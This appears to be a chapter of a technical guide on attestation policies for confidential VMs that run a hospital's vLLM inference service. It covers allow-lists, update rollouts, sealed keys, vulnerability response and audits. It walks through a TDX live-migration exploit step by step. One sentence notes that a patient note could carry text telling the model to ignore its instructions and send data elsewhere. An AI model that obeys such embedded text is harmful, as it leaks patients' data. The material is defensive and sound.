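During a rollout, the most troublesome case is an attacker restoring the old version of an updated program. Until the machine restarts, its log contains entries for both versions. If the verifier rechecks the whole log after the operator removes the old version's hash, it will reject an uncompromised machine because of the old entry. If it checks only new entries, it will miss the attack. Restarting the machine after the update but before removing the old hash solves both problems because it begins a new log.

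### Generating the list from packages

Sasaki and colleagues report that dynamically generated policies mitigate the problems that Ruffin's team found. Such policies clearly help with false alarms, since the list can include an update's hashes before any machine installs it. It's less clear how a better list would close the gaps in Wang's messages, because in most of them the log has no entry for the verifier to compare.

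Keylime has a tool that generates an allow-list from a repository of RPM packages, the format that Red Hat's distributions use. The company can copy the repository on a fixed date, generate the list from that copy, and let its machines install updates only from there:

```
keylime-policy create runtime --local-rpm-repo /srv/rpm-2026-12-01 \
  -m /dev/null -o policy.json
keylime-policy sign runtime -r policy.json -k policy-key.pem
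```

Without the `-m /dev/null` option, according to the documentation, the tool tries to read the measurement list of the machine it runs on, so malware on that machine could end up on the allow-list. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* recommends creating the policy in a secure environment, ideally on an encrypted computer that is permanently offline.

Even a perfect list of package contents can miss some changes. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) explains that packages also contain installation scripts, which can alter the system's configuration. The resulting configuration may depend on installation order, so nobody can list every valid hash in advance.

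### Signed packages and immutable images

Another approach is to sign each file and have the machine report the signatures with the hashes. The verifier then needs only the signer's certificate, so an update passes without a change to the list. But the distribution has to sign every file, and Ozga and colleagues found that proposals to do this hadn't won enough support from the Linux communities.

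The Trusted Software Repository (TSR) sits between the machines and the distribution's download servers. It rewrites unsafe installation scripts so that they have predictable results, then signs the files. It supports 99.76% of the packages in Alpine Linux's main and community repositories and makes the repository only 3.6% larger.

TSR also protects the first step of the update procedure. A dishonest mirror, which is a server with a copy of the repository, can offer an old vulnerable package or hide an update, and every signature will still be valid. TSR queries several mirrors and accepts the version that a majority reports. With five mirrors, it tolerates two dishonest ones. Reaching agreement took at most 2.2 seconds with official Alpine mirrors on three continents.

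TSR keeps its signing key in an SGX enclave, but Ozga and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks on SGX from their threat model. Given what happened to Secret Network, an operator should plan for that key being stolen. An organisation can also sign files itself, and Red Hat's *Chapter 25. Extending, customizing, and troubleshooting kernel integrity subsystem* shows how to create a certificate for this.

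With an immutable image, the operator replaces the whole read-only system at once, which avoids most file-level changes. A few measurements cover everything in the image, as with the guest images described earlier. Some files still have to change while the system runs. For example, Kairos, which makes immutable Linux systems, documents a Keylime setup in which the agent's keys and certificates have to survive restarts, so they can't be part of the image.

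| | File hashes | Signed files | Immutable image |
|---|---|---|---|
| List changes for each update | Often thousands of hashes | None, unless the signing key changes | A few values |
| Result if a machine updates before the list | Fails at the first new file | Passes | Fails after the restart |
| Old vulnerable version | Fails once the operator removes its hashes | Passes until someone excludes it | Fails once the operator removes its values |
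| Main requirement | A list that matches the packages exactly | A signature on every file and predictable installation scripts | A restart for each update and separate storage for changing data |

The immutable image is the best choice for single-purpose confidential VMs, such as the hospital's inference server. Signed files suit general-purpose hosts where many teams install software. File hashes are worth the trouble if the operator controls the package repository and can stop machines from updating on their own.

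### When an unknown measurement appears

Whatever the method, the verifier will sometimes report an unexpected value. The operator should isolate the machine first and investigate afterwards. In a test in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected an unapproved script in under a second and then revoked the server's network encryption key. The other servers cut off the connection about three seconds after the violation.

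Isolation means giving the machine no new keys or patient data. It shouldn't include an immediate restart, which would clear the security chip's registers and begin a new log. The operator should save the evidence and the log, then:

1. Compare the log with one from a known good machine of the same type, to find the first file or component that differs.
2. Check whether the machine was due for an update and whether that update includes the component.
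3. Obtain the component from the vendor's signed package or rebuild it, and check that its hash is the unknown value.

Only the third check identifies the code. An attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can make a change on the right day, so matching dates aren't enough.

| What the verifier sees | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 hosts in today's batch report a new kernel hash, which matches the vendor's package | The list is late | Add the hash through the normal approval process |
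| All 50 report the same new hash, but it matches no package | A faulty build or an attack on the update system | Stop the rollout and examine the build |
| One host outside the batch reports an unknown program | A manual change or an intrusion | Keep it isolated, find out who made the change, and reinstall it |
| One updated host reports the old kernel again | A failed update or a rollback | Keep it isolated until someone establishes which |

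Automatically updating reference values is much safer if the new values come from signed packages and never from the machines under appraisal. A verifier that approves any hash that 20 hosts report would avoid most false alarms, but it would also approve malware from a compromised update system, because that malware would reach 50 hosts on the first day.

*SLEUTH* took a related approach by trusting files that Ubuntu's package manager installed through approved commands. None of the more than 10,000 downloaded files triggered an alarm when run. A malicious package from a trusted repository would also pass, so the operator still has to check where packages come from.

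Automatic isolation has its own risk. Keylime's documentation warns that false failures can cascade if other systems act on the results. It also explains that any program on the machine can add entries to the IMA log and that the verifier can't distinguish them from real ones. An attacker with access to many hosts could therefore make them all fail at once. The verifier can safely withhold new keys from any number of hosts, but once it has disconnected, say, 5% of the fleet, a person should decide whether to disconnect more.

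### Disks and keys sealed to old measurements

An update can also lock a machine out of its disk. Sasaki and colleagues describe how a TPM can seal data to particular register values, so that the machine can unseal it only when the registers hold those values. If the disk key is sealed to the old kernel's measurements, the machine can't unseal it after booting the new kernel. At 50 hosts a day, overlooking this for one day's batch would leave 50 machines locked out of their disks until someone entered a recovery key.

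The company can avoid the problem by preparing a second sealed copy before the restart:

1. Calculate the register values that the new software will produce.
2. Seal another copy of the disk key to those values while the old system is still running.
3. Restart, and confirm that the new copy unlocks the disk.
4. Delete the old copy once there is no need to return to the old version.

The company needs the old sealed copy of the disk key until the new system has started successfully, because it can't go back after a failed update without it. If it never deletes that copy, an attacker can start the old, vulnerable kernel and unseal the key. Deletion doesn't help if the attacker has already copied the sealed file, because the same TPM will still unseal it under the old kernel. After discovering a serious flaw, the company should therefore re-encrypt the disk with a new key. It should also keep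 a recovery key away from the machine, since a firmware update may change a register in a way nobody predicted.

Sealing works only with registers whose values are predictable. The value of IMA's register usually isn't, so sealing the disk key to it could leave the disk locked after a routine restart. *PDRIMA* (2025) mentions a protocol by Sassu and colleagues that seals keys to predictable IMA values. Without a protocol like this, the company should seal only to the registers that cover the firmware and boot files.

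A key service avoids resealing because it releases the disk key after remote attestation and the new values are already on the allow-list from step 2. However, no host can then restart while the key service is down. After a power cut, the key service's own machines have to start first, so they need disk keys they can unseal locally.

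## Keeping up with releases of machine-learning software

The container that runs the model changes much more often than the firmware and operating system underneath it. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, has aimed for a new release every two weeks since November 2025. If the hospital's service runs on vLLM, an exact-hash policy needs a new digest about 26 times a year.

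### A year of releases

| Software | Releases | Period |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 21 feature releases, 0.13.0 to 0.33.0 | December 2025 to early November 2026 |
| PyTorch, the framework that vLLM uses | 4, from 2.11 to 2.14 | March to September 2026 |
| NVIDIA's data-centre driver for Linux | 14, on five branches | Late December 2025 to early August 2026 |
| Buildroot, a tool for building small Linux systems | 5 on one long-term branch | November 2025 to May 2026 |

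Only the vLLM row covers nearly a full year, so the other counts are minimums. The vLLM count is based on the latest version number on the project's Python Package Index page. It assumes that the project skipped no version numbers, and it excludes patches such as 0.20.1. PyTorch's dates run from 23 March, given in PyTorch's *Release 2.11 Schedule Update* (2026), to 2 September, given in the PyTorch (2026) schedule for version 2.14. NVIDIA's driver index lists 13 of the 14 drivers, and the last is in NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026). The Buildroot count comes from a copy of the project's release list, *Release 2026.02.2*.

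The hospital doesn't have to approve all of these. PyTorch comes inside the vLLM container, so it needs no entry of its own. Seven of the 14 drivers belong to the R580 branch, and a service that stays on R580 can ignore the rest. Luu reports that each vLLM release includes 11 Docker images for different processors, CUDA versions and Ubuntu versions (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs). The hospital needs only one of them. That still leaves at least

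$$21 + 7 + 5 = 33$$

approvals a year, without any patches or firmware.

New hardware makes releases more frequent. In October 2026, vLLM (2026) announced support for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems through daily container builds. A hospital that adopts such a system early should pick one build and pin its digest, because following the newest build would require a new approval every day.

Nobody at the hospital can read all the changes either. Version 0.28.0 alone contains 584 commits, according to vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*. For most releases, approval therefore means that the build came from the right source and passed the right tests.

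NVIDIA's compatibility matrix limits which GPU firmware and drivers the hospital can combine, and its notes add exceptions. For example, NVIDIA tells customers who use Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with several GPUs, to install Hopper firmware 1.7.0, because 1.6.0 might make a GPU drop off the bus during boot. The hospital should count only the rows for its own GPU and mode, and check them again before each update.

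### 120 entries or 14

Suppose the hospital currently accepts 3 VBIOS versions, 4 drivers, 2 guest firmware versions and 5 workload images. It can approve whole stacks, with one entry for each complete combination, or approve each component separately:

$$3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 5 = 120 \qquad\qquad 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14$$

A sixth workload image adds 24 entries to the whole-stack list and one to the per-component list. At 26 images a year, the whole-stack list grows by 624 entries and the per-component list by 26.

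The longer list is safer only if someone has tested the combinations and left out the bad ones. If a script generates all 120 entries from the four short lists, both policies accept the same machines.

The per-component list accepts every combination of components, including ones that can't work. vLLM switched its default image to CUDA 13.0 in version 0.20.0. NVIDIA's release notes list CUDA 12 for one R570 driver (*Version 570.211.01(Linux)*, 2026) and CUDA 13 for an R580 driver (NVIDIA, 2026). A server with the R570 driver and a CUDA 13 image would pass appraisal but might fail to start.

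Other combinations could run but be less secure. The newest image might depend on a protection that only the newer guest firmware provides. The host chooses what to start, so a malicious host can pick the weakest combination that the policy accepts.

A few combination rules can exclude these cases. In this example, one of the four drivers is from R570 and one is from R595, and three of the five images use CUDA 13. The last two rules are invented:

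| Rule | Combinations excluded |
|---|---|
| CUDA 13 images need a driver from R580 or later | 18 |
| The oldest VBIOS can't run with the R595 driver | 10 |
| The newest image needs the newer guest firmware | 12 |

Four combinations break two rules, so the rules exclude 36 in total and leave 84. The policy has 14 values and three rules instead of 84 entries.

It is safest to write each rule as a list of what may go together. This one extends the Rego policy from the section on key release, with invented hashes for the container policies:

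```rego
drivers_for := {
  "a71c": {"570", "580", "595"},
  "c20f": {"580", "595"}
}

driver_fits(gpu) if {
  parts := split(gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version"], ".")
  parts[0] in drivers_for[input.tdx.tdx_mrconfigid]
}
```

The operator adds `driver_fits(gpu)` to the conditions in `gpu_ok`. If someone approves a new image but forgets to list its drivers, the lookup finds nothing and the policy rejects the server.

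The driver also needs a rule that pairs it with the guest image, which contains the driver's kernel module. Each new driver therefore also changes the guest image's measurements, which the example above leaves out.

A new release can also make pinned settings obsolete. In version 0.13.0, vLLM moved its attention settings from environment variables to command-line options. If a container policy still pins one of the old variables, the comparison passes even though the variable may no longer control anything. Someone should reread the pinned settings whenever the release notes mention such a change.

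### Reducing the number of approvals

The most useful step is to keep fast-changing software out of the base image. If one VM image holds everything, each of the 33 releases a year changes its launch measurement, which means 132 new digests a year on SEV-SNP with four machine sizes. If a small base image holds the kernel and driver, and vLLM runs in containers covered by the container policy, the 12 driver and operating-system releases need 48 digests and the 21 vLLM releases need 21 policy hashes, for a total of 69 new values.

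The cost is that a bug in the base image's agent, which starts the containers, could undermine every approval of a container.

The base image still needs frequent security fixes. Determinate Systems' *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard* (2026) shows 933 vulnerabilities fixed in a maintained set of packages in the 30 days to 27 August 2026. The vendor's deadlines range from 7 days for critical flaws to 90 days for minor ones. A base image with few packages needs only a small share of these fixes, which is a good reason to leave out everything the driver and the agent don't use.

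With automatic approval, the release pipeline builds the container, tests it and adds its digest to the allow-list, so an urgent fix doesn't have to wait for a person to approve it. However, anyone who controls the pipeline can then approve a program that reads patients' notes.

The pipeline also can't use the Python Package Index to verify where vLLM's own files came from, because none of the files for version 0.33.0 has a provenance record there. The company can instead build vLLM from a reviewed commit, or pin the hash of the published file and accept that the file's origin is unproven.

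A release can pass its tests and still have faults. Luu describes two in version 0.20.0 that vLLM's tests missed. One broke a model when it ran across several NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and the other made a different model much slower. vLLM released two emergency patches within days. It has since added nightly performance and accuracy tests, but those cover only selected models and GPUs. The hospital's pipeline should test the hospital's own model on the type of GPU it uses, and keep the previous digest on the list for a few days in case the hospital has to roll back.

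A compromise is to let a program propose the change and a person accept it. In Apache Beam, a data-processing project, a bot opened a request to update the pinned version of vLLM from 0.10.1.1 to 0.20.0. The gap of ten minor versions shows how far a pin can fall behind before someone updates it.

With scheduled bundles, the company tests one driver, framework and server together and releases them as a set. Four bundles a year would need only four approvals, but a fix that appears the day after a bundle would reach the hospital three months later, in the next one. Intel's *vLLM* lists a container image of version 0.21.0 released on 26 June 2026, four weeks after 0.22.0 came out. Security fixes therefore need an emergency route. Larger jumps between versions are also harder to test. The release list of one downstream project, *Tags*, goes from vLLM 0.13.0 in December 2025 straight to 0.19.0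 in April 2026, so any problem could have come from six versions' worth of changes.

A signer rule removes the routine edits. The hospital can keep exact hashes for the base image and name the company's signing key in the container policy, and the measured agent then accepts any container signed with that key. Because the policy's hash stays the same from release to release, auditors can no longer tell from the evidence which release is running. The agent can solve this by recording each container's digest in a runtime register before starting it. Even with this record, the hospital loses the chance to reject a particular build in advance.

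For patient notes, the best balance seems to be separate layers, with a bot that proposes each digest and a person who accepts it. One approval every two weeks is manageable, and the hospital keeps control over what runs.

### Code that appears after launch

A container's digest covers the files in its image, but an inference server can download or generate more code after it starts. A policy that ignores this code can approve the right container even though the server is running the wrong program.

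| Code | Pin | Measure | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages fetched at startup | Install them during the build, from a list of exact hashes | Record each package's hash in a runtime register before loading it | Block access to package sites |
| Code in a model repository | Fix the repository's revision | Include the code in the root hash of the weights disk | Turn off remote code |
| GPU kernels | Download or compile them during the build | Hash saved kernels before loading them | Turn off compilation at runtime |
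| Plug-ins | Install exact versions during the build | Cover them with the container's digest | Leave them out of the image |

Packages downloaded at startup are the easiest to deal with, because a production server rarely needs to download them then. Even without an attacker, these downloads make a service unpredictable. Luu describes tests that passed on Monday and crashed on Wednesday because the build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a library of GPU code. vLLM now pins every package in its tests with lock files. The hospital's build should do the same, with a hash for each package.

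A model repository can contain Python code that defines the model's structure, and a server runs that code if its operator allows remote code. A fixed revision stops the code from changing but doesn't make it safe, so someone has to read it. Some files that look like data, such as those in Python's pickle format, can also run code when a program loads them. vLLM replaced a caching library in version 0.26.0 to stop using pickle for caching. The simplest rule is to accept only models that vLLM supports without extra code, in a format that holds only weights.

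GPU kernels (small programs that run on a GPU, unrelated to the operating system's kernel) are harder to handle. vLLM's installation instructions include the command `vllm download-kernels`, which fetches precompiled kernels. The build can run this command so that the container's digest covers them. vLLM also uses `torch.compile`, a part of PyTorch that generates kernels for the specific model and GPU. Turning off `torch.compile` makes the server slower.

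Compiled kernels may differ between GPU models or library versions, so the hospital may not have a single hash to expect. It can instead rely on the measurements of the compiler and its inputs, as long as the compilation happens inside the confidential VM. An operator might save the compiled kernels on a disk that the host provides so that the server starts faster, but a malicious host could replace them with kernels that copy the notes. The server should keep the kernels in the VM's memory, or check each saved file against a hash that the host can't change.

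Plug-ins are ordinary packages that add functions to the server. Version 0.26.0 introduced a framework for plug-ins that add endpoints, the addresses where the server accepts requests. Such a plug-in could let someone read data in a way the hospital never reviewed. Turning plug-ins off with an environment variable isn't enough if the host can remove the variable, so unneeded plug-ins should be left out of the image.

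### A vulnerability from report to deleted digest

On 26 October 2026, *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reported a vulnerability in vLLM, CVE-2026-116177. An attacker without a login could exhaust the server's memory through vLLM's support for the Nemotron-VL model. The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x, and version 0.25.0 fixes it.

Suppose the hospital's service still runs 0.24.0 on 1,000 VMs. The first two rows below are real, and the rest are a plausible schedule:

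| Date in 2026 | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July at the latest | vLLM has released 0.25.0, which contains the fix | |
| 26 October | Ferris reports the flaw | At least 93 days |
| 26 October | The hospital searches its saved dependency lists and finds 0.24.0 | Hours |
| 27 October | The company rebuilds the container with a newer vLLM | 1 day |
| 30 October | Tests finish | 3 days |
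| 2 November | Two people approve the new policy hash, and every verifier loads it | 3 days, with a weekend |
| 6 November | The company finishes the rollout, at 250 VMs a day | 4 days |
| 6 November | The hospital removes the old hash | Hours |

The response takes 11 days, and its longest step is the rollout. The wait before the report is more than eight times as long, and attackers could study the fix during those three months because vLLM's source code is public. A hospital that waits for security news can't shorten that wait by approving hashes faster. It would have had the fix long before the report if it had installed every release within a few weeks.

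The company also has to choose which version to upgrade to. Version 0.25.0 is the smallest upgrade that fixes this flaw, but 0.26.0 also fixes a timing error that let attackers get around an earlier security patch. By late October, the current release was about eight versions ahead of 0.24.0. Moving to it brings in more fixes but needs more testing because the company has fallen behind.

This flaw lets an attacker stop the service but, as Ferris describes it, not read the notes. The host can already stop the service, so it would gain little by starting the old container again. The hospital can safely leave the old hash on the list until the rollout ends. For a flaw that lets attackers run code, the hospital should follow the faster emergency schedule from the previous section, because a malicious host could use the old container to copy the notes.

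Sometimes a flaw is made public before there is a patched version to approve. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, October 2026) describes one in LMCache, an add-on that saves and reuses a model's intermediate results. Attackers can exploit it without a login if LMCache's multiprocess server listens on an address that other machines can reach. The company could rebuild the container without LMCache and accept slower answers, or make the server listen only inside the VM. Either change gives the container policy a new hash. The hospital should stop accepting the old hash immediately, even if that causes an outage, because an attacker could get the notes from any VM that still matches it.

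## What a matching measurement does not show

If the hospital approves build 4f20 and a server reports 4f20, the match shows that the server loaded the approved program. It doesn't show that the program is safe, honest or fit for handling patients' notes, so the hospital needs a separate argument for that. That argument can fail because the program has a vulnerability, its maker designed it to leak, something outside the measurement controls it, or someone changes it in memory after the measurement.

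### Approved code with a vulnerability

In 2025, Google's researchers examined version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module, which had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* describes five vulnerabilities in the latest production release at the time. The worst, CVE-2025-30513, let a malicious host take over a confidential VM that had already passed attestation and received its secrets.

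The attack uses live migration, which moves a running VM to another host. Each VM has attributes that determine whether it can migrate and whether it is in debug mode, where the host can read all its memory. The module refuses to import a VM in debug mode, but the receiving host could get around this check:

1. The host begins the import and floods the processor with interrupts, so the module pauses after it has checked and stored the attributes.
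2. During the pause, the host calls the function for setting up a new VM. It requests debug mode and includes one invalid setting.
3. The function turns on debug mode, then reaches the invalid setting and stops with an error, without restoring the old attributes.
4. The host resumes the import. The module doesn't recheck the attributes, so the host can now read the key that decrypts the VM's memory.

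One machine can act as both the sending and receiving host. It could start a migration to itself, never finish it, and keep reading the VM's memory. Google's researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, point out that a migration can happen at any time in a VM's life.

Only VMs that allowed migration were vulnerable, and the evidence shows whether a VM allows it. A policy that required migration to be off would have blocked the attack even before anyone knew about it. The hospital's Rego policy wouldn't have, because it checks only the debug flag, which was still off at attestation.

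The module had other flaws besides these five. Microsoft and Intel had already found six vulnerabilities in version 1.5 in a joint review, published by Intel, that focused particularly on live migration. Google's findings were fixed in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Six months after Google's report, an advisory from Intel (2026) listed new flaws in every version up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16, including those with the fixes.

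### Approved code that lets the operator in

*Is private inference real yet?* examines live AI services that offer attestation. In May 2026, one group of models on a service called Redpill was running on development images. A startup script let the service's operator log in to the machines remotely. The measurement covered this script, so the evidence was correct even though the operator had this access.

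A customer who reads the script can refuse to use the service, but can't accept its hash while blocking the login. The audit doesn't show that anyone used the login to read prompts. Development images often allow logins for debugging, so this one may have been left enabled through carelessness.

If the script had been secret, customers could not have found the login. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, NCC Group's review of WhatsApp's AI service, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) conclude that users must trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour in the parts that aren't open source.

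### Safe code and unmeasured input

The WhatsApp review by Trail of Bits, which found the unmeasured file of environment variables described earlier, recommends that a confidential VM treat everything outside the measurement as hostile. Other audits have found different inputs with the same problem:

- **Network devices.** Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the host could attach extra network interfaces to WhatsApp's VMs, which could have let private data out. Meta has fixed this.
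- **Build caches.** Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, tested Venice, an AI service whose gateway decrypts users' prompts. The gateway builds its code at boot using a cache that survives restarts, instead of running a fixed binary that the measurement covers. If the host can alter the cache, the approved build instructions could produce a different gateway.
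- **Shared libraries.** *Attestable Audit* points out that a library installed in the program's environment can change without changing the program's hash.

An operator can look for such inputs by changing one thing the host supplies, such as a file, device or startup option, and restarting the VM. Either the evidence should change or the VM should reject the altered input. Trail of Bits says that this kind of test, with deliberately bad input, would have caught many of the problems it found. *Is private inference real yet?* reports that none of the inputs the operator controls can affect how Tinfoil's service handles prompts.

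Nobody can measure the patients' notes in advance. A note could contain text telling the model to ignore its instructions and send data elsewhere, and the hashes of the server and weights would still match. Limits on tools and network access reduce the harm, but the model could still follow such text.

### Code changed after the measurement

*Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) lists the assumptions behind attestation with a TPM. One is that nobody can overwrite the software after it is measured. Sadeghi and Stüble thought this was hard to guarantee, since an attacker could exploit a bug in the operating system or alter memory that the system had temporarily moved to disk.

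Confidential VMs make such changes harder but not impossible. The fake devices that a malicious host could have added to WhatsApp's VMs could write to memory as well as read it. An attacker could therefore have replaced the code that handles messages, and later reports would still have contained the approved launch measurement. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a flaw in AMD's firmware, CVE-2025-54510, that let a malicious hypervisor change BIOS settings and the routing of device memory. The flaw put the secrecy and integrity of SEV-SNP guests at risk. Google has applied a fix on its own hosts.

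Fresh evidence doesn't reveal these changes, because neither the launch measurement nor the runtime registers record what an attacker writes directly into memory. The policy has to rely on minimum firmware versions and on measuring the host's hardware tables.

### Attesting properties instead of hashes

Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that machines attest properties, such as strict separation between programs or compliance with a privacy law, instead of software hashes. They argued that a relying party doesn't care which operating system a machine runs as long as it meets the requirements. With hashes, the relying party has to evaluate every system and patch level. Since that is impractical, it will probably accept a few mainstream products and shut out alternatives such as Linux. Attackers can also learn from the hashes exactly which software a machine runs, and an update can make sealed data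 unreadable even if the new version is just as safe.

A machine can't easily work out its own properties, so the proposal relies on a trusted authority. The authority examines a configuration and signs a property certificate:

$$\text{certificate} = \text{Sign}_{\text{authority}}(S, P)$$

$S$ is the configuration's hash and $P$ is the property. In the simplest version, an extended TPM checks the certificate's signature, compares $S$ with its own measurement, and checks that $P$ is the property the relying party asked for. It then signs a statement containing only $P$ and the relying party's fresh random number, so the relying party never sees $S$.

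The authority could be a government body or a laboratory that evaluates products against published security profiles. Both sides have to trust it completely, because a machine with a false certificate would pass every check. *Attestable Audit* notes that a certificate proves only that the authority signed it, not that the authority inspected anything.

Hiding the hash also reduces the hospital's control. If release 7 has a flaw, the hospital can't exclude it by hash and has to wait for the authority to revoke the certificate. Sadeghi and Stüble suggest short validity periods but call them unsatisfying. A better compromise for the hospital is an endorsement of a visible hash, like the conditional endorsements in the first section, because the hospital can then use the authority's opinion and still reject a particular build.

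### Attestable audit, step by step

Takuma Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (October 2026) replaces the authority with a public program that runs in a confidential environment. The program examines secret source code and signs its findings. A second public program performs an attestable build, which ties the source to the binary.

1. **Build.** The company gives its source code and build configuration to the builder. The builder hashes both, compiles the program, and signs a certificate with the two hashes and the program's expected measurement.
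2. **Audit.** The company gives the same source and build configuration to the auditor, along with a public audit configuration that specifies the tools and their settings. The auditor signs a certificate with the two hashes, the audit configuration and the verdicts.
3. **Deployment.** The company starts the program and sends both certificates to the hospital's verifier.
4. **Attestation.** The running server reports its measurement as usual.
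5. **Checking the certificates.** The verifier computes the expected measurements of the builder and auditor from their public releases. It then checks that genuine copies of both produced the certificates.
6. **Joining the certificates.** The verifier compares the values that should agree.

Here is the last step with invented values:

| Value | Build certificate | Audit certificate | Running server |
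|---|---|---|---|
| Source digest | 63c8 | 63c8 | |
| Build configuration digest | 0b5f | 0b5f | |
| Program measurement | d714 | | d714 |
| Verdict | | No serious findings | |

The running server's evidence does not contain the source digest or the audit verdict. The verifier uses the measurement d714 to find the build certificate, then uses the source digest in that certificate, 63c8, to find the audit. If the company changes the code after the audit by adding a line that copies prompts, the new build has a different source digest and the verifier rejects it.

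The builder and auditor must be open to inspection, or the hospital would just be trusting whoever supplied their reference values. The builder and auditor also need a neutral host, because a company with physical access to the machine could extract its attestation keys and use them to forge its own certificates. Imamura cites an attack that extracts these keys with equipment costing less than $1,000.

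The prototype runs a syntax check and Bandit, a security scanner for Python, on a script inside an SGX enclave. It produced a valid signed report that covers the verdicts and the script's hash. Imamura gives no timings, and the prototype only creates audit certificates, so it doesn't test joining them with build certificates.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier project with a similar name, runs safety benchmarks on AI models in a confidential environment. Its prototype was slow and expensive, largely because it ran the model on a CPU. The paper estimates that using confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

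### What a company could still hide

**Unfavourable results.** As with tests of secret weights, a company can show only its best results. Suppose a tool that tests a program with random inputs has a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw in each run. If the company makes ten independent runs, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is

$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

The hospital should specify the tools and settings, and it should choose the random starting values after the company commits to a source digest. If it requires ten such runs and sees all the results, the chance that every run misses the flaw is about 0.1%. The hospital should also ask about abandoned attempts, because the company could make a trivial change to the source and try again.

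The auditor proves that a tool ran, but the tool may still miss problems. Google's researchers used two static-analysis tools on the TDX module and got few results. They relied mainly on a close review of the module's functions, with help from language models. A clean result from either tool would have been weak evidence that migration was safe.

Deliberate leaks may be harder to detect than mistakes. Bandit flags risky coding patterns, so a server that copies prompts to the operator's log could pass because writing to a log is normal. A dishonest company can also run the public auditor privately and adjust its code until the auditor flags nothing.

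As in any attestable build, the compiler could be malicious. Imamura's defence is that anyone can inspect the builder, but the build configuration stays secret and the hospital sees only its hash. If the configuration can turn on hidden features or add libraries, harmless source code could produce a program that leaks data. The hospital should require either an audit that covers the configuration or a builder that allows only a short public list of settings.

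### Human review tied to a hash

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group for data-centre hardware, has outside experts review firmware under its *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (SAFE, 2023). The device's maker chooses an approved reviewer and gives it the source code. After the maker has fixed what it can, the reviewer checks the fixes and signs a short machine-readable report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists the vulnerabilities with severity scores.

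A policy could accept firmware only if it has such a report, the reviewer is still approved, and no open vulnerability has a score above a chosen limit. It should also require a suitable scope. Scope 1 covers the code and architecture, scope 2 adds the boundaries between trusted components, and scope 3 adds physical attacks. Before using the report, the operator must check that the firmware hash in it corresponds to what the device measures, since a hash of the update file may differ from the measurement.

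A SAFE report doesn't mean that the firmware is secure. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that a review has no pass or fail result and that the maker decides whether to publish the report. The maker can also leave out findings that need more time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. A new report with no findings could therefore omit a serious flaw that the maker already knows about. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a newer set of requirements that reviewers can test firmware against, which allows a SAFE report to confirm compliance.

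Human reviewers can recognise suspicious behaviour that a scanner would miss, but they are slow. Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days on WhatsApp's service. If the hospital wanted that much work on each of vLLM's 26 releases a year, it would need

$$26 \times 115 = 2{,}990 \text{ person-days}$$

or about 14 full-time reviewers. SAFE limits the work by having the reviewer concentrate on what has changed since the last reviewed release.

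Even a large review isn't exhaustive. NCC Group reported 21 findings on WhatsApp's service, while Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28, eight of them high-severity. NCC Group also warns that the code it reviewed may differ from the code Meta launched. A customer can't apply such a review to a running server unless someone connects the reviewed code to the server's measurement.

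### Code that anyone can examine

Anyone can examine public source code or binaries, so the company doesn't choose the examiner. Apple publishes its production builds and, as Unmitigated Risk notes, provides a virtual research environment for testing them. By contrast, *OpenPcc* (2026) describes the guarantees of Google's Private AI Compute as difficult to verify because the code is closed and there is no binary to inspect. Outsiders must rely on reports such as NCC Group's (2025), which notes that its coverage of several components was limited.

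Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) lists outside auditing as a basic requirement. Bakos Lang and colleagues think full verification would require open source code for every file, reproducible builds, and attestation that covers all of it. Binaries alone are still useful, but finding a well-hidden leak in them takes much more work.

Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. A policy can require a waiting period, but it should also require a signed statement from someone who has examined the release.

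| Method | What a policy could require | When an update makes it stale |
|---|---|---|
| Attestable audit | Chosen tools and settings, acceptable verdicts, and matching source digests | At the first source change, although the company can rerun the audit automatically |
| OCP SAFE report | A signed report for the exact firmware, with a suitable scope and no serious open findings | At the next firmware release, until a reviewer has examined the changes |
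| Public source and binaries | A reproducible build or published binary, a waiting period, and a named examiner's signature | At the next release, which for vLLM comes about every two weeks |

A newly discovered flaw can overturn any of these reviews even if nothing has been updated. Attestable audit also shares a weakness with attestable builds. If Intel or AMD withdraws trust in the firmware of the processor that produced the certificates, the company has to run the build and audit again on a patched machine. Unless the build is reproducible, the new build may have a different measurement, in which case the company also has to redeploy the program.

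### Why the hash is still worth checking

Even if the hospital still has to trust an examiner, it needs the hash to tell whether the examiner's report is about the program now handling its notes. If the company passed a review in March and installed a different program in April, an exact-hash policy would reject the new one.

The hash also lets one inspection cover many machines. If an expert examines build 4f20, the findings apply to all 1,000 VMs that report it, including those that start next week. If someone finds a flaw in 4f20, the hospital knows which VMs to stop and which keys to replace.

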